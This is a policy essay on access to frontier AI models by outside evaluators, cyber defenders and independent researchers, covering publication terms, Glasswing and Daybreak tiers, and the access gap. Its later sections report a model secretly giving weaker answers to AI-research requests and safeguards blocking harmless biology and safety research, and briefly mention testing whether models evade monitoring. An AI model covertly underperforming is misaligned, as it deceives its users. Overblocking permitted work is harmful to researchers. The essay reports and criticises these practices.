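In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. METR's president, Chris Painter, is one of its many co-authors, so the standard partly reflects what evaluators want from developers.

Charnock and colleagues quote its main rule on access, which requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The right access therefore depends on what is being tested. An evaluator needs the safeguards that customers will face when testing whether customers can get a model to help with a cyberattack, but needs those safeguards turned off when testing whether the model is capable of carrying one out.

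AEF-1 also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. The forum recommends fine-tuning access if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. This is sensible, because customers could otherwise bring out abilities that evaluators had no way to test for.

The main rule's weakness is that developers and evaluators can disagree about what access is "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues complain that neither AEF-1 nor the EU code specifies when each method of access is necessary. If a developer says black-box access is sufficient, an evaluator who disagrees may need deeper access to prove it. AEF-1 would be more useful if developers and evaluators agreed in advance which claims require which kind of access.

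### Who controls the findings

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the page. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

OpenAI had the legal right to block METR from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish whatever was based only on information that had since become public. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

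Under these terms, better access can give the developer more control over what evaluators publish. Evaluators who test a version without safeguards or read a model's raw reasoning rely on material the public will never see, so they may need the developer's permission to report a dangerous ability. Those who test only the commercial product can eventually publish everything, but are more likely to miss such an ability.

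OpenAI seems to have made only light use of its review, though a harsher finding would be a better test of the arrangement. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had left out of an earlier report, apparently the one on GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. Sato said the conclusions and tone had not changed. Both accounts come from METR, but they are more credible because it was open about the restrictions and named some of the cuts.

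METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give readers more information to judge by. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

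METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. An appendix explained the differences, as did an appendix to its review of the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report (METR, 2026). Readers could therefore see how METR's opinion changed during its discussions with the company. If evaluators published only a final version, readers could not tell a justified correction from a concession to pressure.

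METR had more control as the evaluator in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

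This is better than letting the company approve the whole text, because it protects trade secrets without giving the company control over how much concern the evaluator expresses. The company can still weaken a criticism by withholding the evidence behind it, so evaluators should say when that has happened.

The EU code goes further on publication after launch. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and not using findings as threats. A company's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days after the company learns of a finding, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. That limit is about six weeks, far shorter than the nine or twelve months common in genomics embargoes. But with 49 days between releases, a six-week delay could still last for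 most of the time that a model is its developer's newest.

The code has no such deadline for evaluators who test a model before launch. Companies must include any available reports from these evaluators in the file they send to the EU's AI Office, while respecting confidentiality and leaving the evaluators in control of publication. This protects a report the evaluator is free to publish, but doesn't clearly override a confidentiality agreement that restricts publication. Draft review is fairly common in other fields, and 28% of the genomics projects in Joly and colleagues' survey required it. But the genomics reviewers were protecting their claim to publish first, while an AI developer is reviewing a judgement on its own product.

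### Whether evaluators can say they were refused access

A developer can also avoid a bad report by refusing access, and the public may never hear about the refusal. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) lists "confirming we don't have access to something" among the slips its staff should avoid.

METR has good reason to give the same non-answer whenever it is asked whether it has access to an unreleased model. If it said it had no access to unreleased models from two companies and declined to comment on a third, listeners would guess that it was testing the third company's model. That guess could reveal a launch date or affect a share price.

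However, the policy also protects developers that refuse access. METR's list of evaluations has no report on Claude Fable 5, one of the most important releases of 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic refused access, METR lacked the staff or preferred other work, or METR tested the model without publishing.

There is much less reason to keep an evaluator's early access secret once a model is on sale. The launch date no longer needs protecting, and the evaluator could say whether it tested the model before release, and which version, without revealing how the model works. Some secrecy might still be justified for cyber or biological testing, where naming those who have a version without safeguards could make them targets. METR's policy doesn't show that any developer forbids evaluators from disclosing early testing, but evaluators would find it easier to do so if contracts expressly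 allowed it after launch.

On this point, the EU code helps regulators more than the public. Signatories must tell the AI Office what access and resources they gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators tell it directly. After seeing many such reports, the office could notice if a company keeps offering poor terms.

### Leaks, staff time and launch dates

Developers have real reasons to limit access, since a leak could reveal design secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another.

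Most of the proposed remedies come from industries that already let auditors see secrets. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire automatically, restrict each person to the information they need, and log what everyone does. They can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on site. Tlaie and Farrell, in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), recommend several layers of defence, because no single measure will stop both a hacker and a dishonest insider.

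A more ambitious option is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that runs the evaluator's tests on the model without showing either side the other's secrets. With current versions, everyone has to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. Ordinary hosted access with good logging is more realistic for now.

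Evaluators can also reduce the risk. METR refers to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's answers. It trains new staff with mock questioning and keeps a log of slips and near misses. Even so, in 2026 attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the two incidents support developers' view that evaluators are targets.

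The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) proposes matching each kind of access to its security risks and agreeing on common access tiers. Google supported the project, so a developer's concerns may have influenced it. Common tiers would also help evaluators, who could prepare for a known set of security requirements instead of negotiating them with each company.

That would also save staff time, which is scarcest just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and one staff member to coordinate each evaluation. Both measures would cost little for companies of this size. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, presents outside assessments as a supplement to internal ones, to use "where appropriate". Under that approach, the companies would decide when an outside assessment is worthwhile, even though they have the most to lose from a bad result.

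Launch dates are the hardest constraint. Twenty business days take up more than half of a 49-day release cycle if the developer waits for the model to be finished. Starting earlier avoids the delay, but the model may change before release. As a compromise, the developer can let evaluators build and debug their tests on an early snapshot, then repeat the important ones on the final version.

Regular assessments avoid some of the deadline pressure, since they don't have to finish before a particular launch. METR ran its first joint exercise with four companies in February and March 2026, and another between August and October. Such exercises can also cover models that a company uses internally and may never sell. METR argues that evaluators can't settle some questions in a traditional pre-launch test, such as whether models are learning to evade their developer's monitoring, because the answer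 requires deep access to internal systems. But at the current pace, an assessment twice a year would miss several releases, so a developer would still need a shorter test of each major model before launch.

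## Cyber defenders and commercial partners

Some cyber defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, whereas outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later offered these defenders the model's successors. The defenders run the model on their own software, so unlike evaluators, they benefit from it directly.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

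A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Anthropic's earlier models could find vulnerabilities but could rarely exploit them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes the company's account of one experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

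Mythos Preview also found old flaws that people and software had missed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic said it had no safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing such a model. It also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Project Glasswing was meant to give the owners of important software time to fix flaws before then.

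Willison points out that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but thinks the caution was justified. Maintainers of Linux and the file-transfer tool curl had already described a flood of good bug reports written by AI. Independent tests by the British government's AI Security Institute also found that the model was significantly better at simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

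### The partners and their terms

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 12 members: Anthropic itself; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, bringing the number of initial partners to roughly 50.

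On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

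Partners could use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic expected them to search their code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that test a system's defences. The 40 or so additional organisations could also scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

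Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If 200 organisations shared the credits equally, each would get up to $500,000, which would cover up to 20 billion input tokens if none of it were spent on output. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

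Partners had only a loose duty to share their findings. They would exchange information and best practices "to the extent they’re able", and the public terms set no deadline for doing so. Some discretion was necessary, because a company can't safely publish a flaw it hasn't fixed. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published a first update after 45.

### From a list of partners to an application form

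Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June, followed by Mythos 5.1 and then Mythos 5.2 in November. The current model costs much less, starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Life scientists can apply through a separate verification programme.

Security teams now apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded on October 6. It has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and Glasswing's existing members move to the highest tier. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

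| Tier | Who can apply | Extra permissions | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

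Every applicant verifies their identity or business and describes their security work. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of competence. A penetration testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither can still qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, two of its testers hold recognised certificates, and it can document recent work.

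The US government helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't qualify an applicant by itself, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

In April, an independent bug hunter had almost no chance of joining a group of 50 organisations. Now a bug hunter can apply for Mythos and expect an answer in about two days, though that version will refuse more requests than a Glasswing member's. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion and election interference.

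### What the head start produced

By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

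Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total. The best figures on patches are from its own, separate scan of open-source software. By May 22, it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%).

Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard that counts open-source flaws of every severity, including those that other Claude models found. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, and the November figures from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

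| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more. This estimate is rough because some reports are false alarms, as Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check, and because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also removed duplicates from the November total, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

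In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. His first complaint still has some merit. Anthropic has partly answered the second by publishing a ledger of more than 7,000 entries. Each entry is a cryptographic hash, a code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the description. The ledger doesn't cover flaws that partners found in their own products, so readers still have to take the figure of 10,000 on trust.

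Patches are slow mainly because people have to write them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. High-severity and critical flaws took two weeks on average to fix. Businesses that scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An organisation with its own code and paid engineers can evidently make much better use of a head start than a volunteer can.

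The head start was also shorter than the customary time for fixing flaws. Researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing a new vulnerability, so that the software's owner can fix it. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 63 days after announcing Glasswing. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to protect people whose software still had flaws.

### How much came from the model

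Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

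The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, published vulnerabilities of high or critical severity were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and participants might have found many of the same flaws by spending much more on an older model. The security startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

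The curl project is a useful test because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Both help when human reviewers are the bottleneck.

Epoch AI's findings support withholding the model more than they support the claim that partners needed it. A public release would have given attackers a rare ability to write exploits, while defenders could perhaps have found many of the flaws with public models and enough money. A cheaper version of Glasswing might have given more organisations credits for Opus and kept Mythos for confirming the most serious flaws.

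### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI began with wider access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that started earlier in 2026 and let security professionals verify their identity in exchange for fewer refusals. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers, the top one offering a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much smaller group.

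OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted different things. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which followed in May, was not meant to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), it was mainly trained to refuse less. For organisations outside the programme, the main difference was therefore that the public model refused more requests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, by contrast, was far better at exploits than anything the company sold to the public.

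In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme as two tiers of Daybreak, its set of security products. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for teams whose work includes writing exploits or attacking systems with permission. The table combines OpenAI's terms for Daybreak with those of its separate programme for biologists, set out in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

| Programme | Eligibility | Vetting | Extra permissions |
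|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, companies and governments | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key; for organisations, questions about their security work and plans | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, with stronger checks | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; use of GPT-5.6-Cyber |
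| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | A further approval and a check of their security setup | Use of OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |
| Life-science special access | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | Biosafety, security and the intended use | More detailed answers on biology that could help or harm |

The gap between Blue and Red can be very wide. In an OpenAI test, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0% of advanced requests, such as ones about getting around a login system, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access (OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026)). The test consisted of the kind of request that Red is for, so it understates how much Blue helps with routine defence. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber at finding and reporting vulnerabilities,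 apparently because its reports were more detailed.

Blue members also wait longer for reduced safeguards on new models. They get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but only organisations with Red access get reduced safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher has to use an older model or accept the same refusals as the public.

Days before the August announcement, OpenAI also delayed Astra for everyone because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The public can now use Astra with ordinary safeguards.

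In biology, OpenAI is much more selective. Besides restricting GPT-Rosalind, it runs a special access programme that loosens the restrictions on its other services for biologists, though it still blocks help with weapons. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative, so a laboratory without a service agreement cannot apply, however good its biosafety record. A contract makes it easier to check who a user is and to enforce the rules, but requiring one makes a safety decision depend on whether the institution is a customer.

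### What customers, investors and cloud providers get

An affiliate privilege is earlier or fuller access that comes from a tie to the producer, such as an investment or a commercial contract. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, four of Glasswing's eleven outside launch members, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. The first three also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which Anthropic used to offer Mythos Preview to partners. Those three companies therefore stood to gain as users, sellers and investors.

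That doesn't prove investment got them access. Anthropic gave potential damage as its reason for choosing partners and didn't mention investment. But investment contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any of them guarantees early access to new models.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to a group of "trusted customer partners" before its launch and quoted one of them, the security firm SpecterOps, in the announcement. Since August 21, businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. This is a sensible way to widen access because it makes it hard for customers to ask for an exploit.

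OpenAI tells applicants, however, that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee Daybreak access. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, but customers of its Bedrock service need extra safeguards that aren't yet generally available before they can use the Cyber Verification Program. Google and Microsoft customers can already enrol, and Amazon's customers can get access through Anthropic's own platform on AWS.

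Permission to build a restricted model into a product may be the privilege that matters most to competitors. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a partner programme for security vendors in June. By August, Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could use OpenAI's models in security products and in work for their customers. Ordinary Daybreak members can use them only internally. A rival outside the partner programme might be unable to offer the same service, even with equally good engineers.

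Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios left open whether those with access would build products that others couldn't match. Epoch AI has questioned the model's advantage in finding flaws, which suggests that lacking access may be less of a disadvantage than the lobbying implied.

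Share prices don't settle the matter either. Shares in seven security companies fell by 5% to 11% in March, when news of Mythos leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). The seven included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which Anthropic named as partners in April, and Okta and Zscaler, which it did not. Investors seem to have feared that AI would replace security products in general.

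Smaller vendors now have a formal way to apply. A firm in the Cyber Verification Program can apply to use Claude in work for clients, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Anthropic will also consider defensive products that never show customers the model's raw output, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

### Applicants abroad and smaller organisations

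All eleven outside members that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. The June expansion was more international. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the US export controls cut off foreign users, and access to Mythos 5 was at first restored only for approved American organisations.

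The EU had to wait twice. Anthropic was responsible for the first delay, negotiating with the EU for weeks while the first partners were already fixing their software. The US government then caused another delay when its export controls cut the EU off. A European bank or power company had no say in either delay, even if it ran the same software as an American partner.

Nationality could still matter in the highest tier. Anthropic's published rules for the Cyber Verification Program don't exclude foreign organisations, but a foreign grid operator that wants Specialized Access must go through a review involving the US government. Some operators would reasonably hesitate to describe their weakest systems to another country's officials. The US government's own list of trusted partners creates a similar problem.

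Neither company's programme page gives approval rates, so it is hard to tell how often either refuses foreign applicants. NIH's approval figures for the GAIN genomics data show that an organisation that controls access can publish such numbers without naming anyone. Approval rates by country and size of organisation would show whether the rules work differently in practice than their wording suggests.

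The main obstacles for small organisations are money and staff. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to provide credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI invites critical-infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*). Credits are less useful to volunteers who already have more bug reports than they can handle. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, was spending hours a day on security reports before Glasswing began. Paying engineers to write and check patches would probably help such projects more.

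### Damage as a test for choosing partners

The case for choosing partners by potential damage is strong. When Microsoft or the Linux community fixes a flaw, the fix can protect people and companies outside Glasswing, whereas a small local business that fixes its own website mainly protects itself and its customers. If only 50 organisations can safely have a model, it makes sense to start with those whose software many others depend on.

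The damage test also explains much of the overlap with Anthropic's investors and customers. Companies that run the world's cloud services can afford to invest in AI developers, and a serious attack on them would be a disaster. A list based only on potential damage would almost certainly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Including the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, also fits this test better than a commercial explanation.

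The omissions are more suspicious. Anthropic acknowledged that its first group had too few members from the power, water and hospital industries, where attacks can be catastrophic. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, described the original programme as limited to "a few major technology companies". Anthropic probably started with organisations it knew and could set up quickly, which is understandable in an emergency. But this still gave an advantage to companies already close to Anthropic, which took eight weeks to correct the balance.

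According to Axios, developers also have a commercial motive, because selective access lets them charge for dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers. The credits are consistent with this motive, since a partner that builds its security work around free Mythos usage is likely to become a paying customer when the credits run out. This doesn't make the programme less useful for defence, but it is a good reason not to leave the choice of partners entirely to the developer selling access.

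A damage test can also lead to bad choices when the people applying it are impartial. Anthropic's figure of 100 million people describes most partners and isn't a strict minimum, but a company whose software serves only Finland would fall far short of it, because the country has fewer than six million people. The test also doesn't measure how much the model would help. Suppose an attack on a large cloud company would affect 200 million people, and early access cuts the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.9%. Access then protects an average of 200,000 people a year. If an attack on a neglected hospital system would affect 20 million people, and access cuts the yearly chance from 10% to 5%, it protects an average of one million. Giving access to the hospital system would therefore protect five times as many people, even though an attack on it would affect one-tenth as many.

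These numbers are invented, but the curl result suggests the problem is real, because well-tested software may have few flaws left to find. A better test would consider the likely damage, how much the model would reduce the risk, and whether the organisation has people to fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work on this scale. Such a body could apply the same test to Anthropic's investors and their competitors, though it would still need Anthropic's agreement to give anyone the model.

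## Independent researchers and the gap behind company staff

Independent researchers have little chance of early access when developers choose partners by how much damage an attack on them could cause, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing, because an attack on a university department or a small non-profit would harm few people. They usually get a new model when the public does, by which time the developer's own staff may have used it for months. In *Model access for third-parties*, a LessWrong post, Nardo (2026) calls this difference the "model access gap" and argues that it could grow very large.

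### Studying a model and using one

Some researchers study the model itself, while others use it as a tool for their work, and they need different kinds of access.

To study a model, researchers often have to alter it or look inside it. A commenter on Nardo's post lists fine-tuning, access to the model's internals, and "prefilling", which means writing the start of the model's answer for it to continue. Researchers also need the model to stay the same while they test it. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found that most developers disclosed too little about changes to their models and filters for others to reproduce results. Researchers also often couldn't get base models, which are the versions that exist before post-training.

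Some of these research tools also help rivals copy a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from keeping the record of the model's thinking when they edit earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people had used such edits to extract that thinking. The change has probably also taken a useful method away from researchers who study how a model reacts to an altered history.

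A safety researcher using a model as a research tool might want hundreds of copies of the best one to write and run experiments. This requires money and generous rate limits, but no view of the model's internals. Nardo's argument is mostly about access to models as tools. The commenter considers access for studying the model itself about equally important. That seems right, since a faster assistant doesn't let researchers examine the model they want to study.

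### Why outsiders fall behind

By "outsiders", Nardo means external safety researchers, auditors and others "trying to make the future go well". The post mostly leaves aside the public, governments and rival developers. It lists five causes of the gap, starting with the one Nardo expects to be most severe.

The worst case is non-release, where a developer keeps its best model private or shares it only with partners such as the military. Nardo estimated a chance of perhaps 10% that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. Another commenter doubted that developers could keep their revenue growing that way. The commenter has been right so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. But a developer could also withhold its largest model and sell smaller ones trained on its output, in which case outsiders would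 keep getting better models but never the best one.

Deployment lag is the time between a model's internal use and its public release. Nardo expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 105 days before the company launched Fable 5, its first public model of that class, so the lag has already exceeded three months. Nardo thinks government involvement will make it longer.

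Safeguards can also stop outsiders from doing work that staff can do with an unrestricted version of the model. Nardo expected this to matter little, partly because outside safety researchers didn't seem to be complaining about it, though several later did in the comments.

Cost and rate limits may prevent outsiders from running a model as heavily as staff do. Nardo expects prices to rise as models use more computing power, but thinks philanthropists could pay if developers sold access without a markup.

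Nardo is less worried about elicitation techniques, methods such as fine-tuning that get the best performance out of a model. Developers tune their models for their own tasks, and Nardo expects much of the benefit to carry over to outsiders' work. Less of it may carry over to policy or philosophy, where good answers are harder to check.

### The projected gap in 2029

A fixed delay in access puts independent researchers further behind company staff when AI is improving faster. Nardo illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research and development.

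| Date | Speed-up with the newest internal model | With a three-month lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8-fold | 2-fold (uncertain) | 1.5-fold (uncertain) |
| February 2029 | 84-fold | 9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| May 2029 | 1,700-fold | 84-fold | 9-fold |

Suppose a software project would take 84 weeks without AI. In February 2029, company staff with the newest model would finish it in one week. Outsiders would need just over nine weeks if they got models three months after staff, and about 25 weeks if they got them six months after. By May 2029, a three-month lag would make outsiders 20 times slower than staff, up from 1.4 times in June 2028.

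These forecasts come from a single model, in which AI reaches superintelligence by May 2029. If progress is slower or steadier, the gap will be smaller. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders often work in fields where AI helps less than in software.

The overstatement could be large if AI can't speed up some parts of a project, such as interviews or waiting for laboratory results. If those parts take up half of the project, an 84-fold speed-up on the other half makes the whole project 1.98 times as fast, and a ninefold speed-up makes it 1.8 times as fast. The three-month lag then reduces outsiders' speed by about 10%, not by a factor of nine. Nardo suggests that closing the gap might be better than a tenfold increase in outside staff, but that would be true only if AI could speed up nearly all of their work.

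### What Fable 5's safeguards blocked

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its system card disclosed a limit on AI research. If a request seemed to involve frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). That is a small share of all requests but could be a large share of researchers' requests. If AI research made up 0.3% of traffic, for example, the limit would affect one in ten AI research requests.

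Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic also objected. Anthropic apologised the day after launch and said it would instead visibly reroute flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

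Hidden limits are particularly bad for research because a scientist who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model or the safeguard caused it. For this reason, one commenter on Nardo's post had stopped using Fable for some work.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that AI researchers everywhere use Claude Code, so it is hard to tell which of them work for competitors. A filter that can't identify competitors has to judge requests by topic, so it also catches other people working on the same topic.

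At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An August update cut these switches by about 85%, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

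Safeguards also interfered with independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Neither score cleanly measures the model's ability.

AI safety researchers who commented on Nardo's post had conflicting experiences. One wrote that Fable blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. Another had used about two million tokens on research with small models such as GPT-2 and had no trouble. The second researcher suspected that something earlier in the first one's long conversation had set off the filter. A researcher at Forethought, which studies the long-term effects of AI, reported fairly frequent blocks on conceptual work during about five days of use. Someone working on ways to control untrustworthy AI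 called the cyber safeguards a "huge issue", including on Opus 4.8.

These are anecdotes from a handful of people, and those whose work Fable had blocked were probably more likely to comment. Anthropic has since loosened the filters, and it expected Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards with Fable 5.1. The comments are good evidence that safeguards sometimes block harmless research, but they don't show how often this happens.

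### What the researcher programmes offer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have programmes that mainly offer researchers free or cheaper use of models already on sale. The table draws on Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of more support for scientists, its help pages, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they get |
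|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | API credits |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project |
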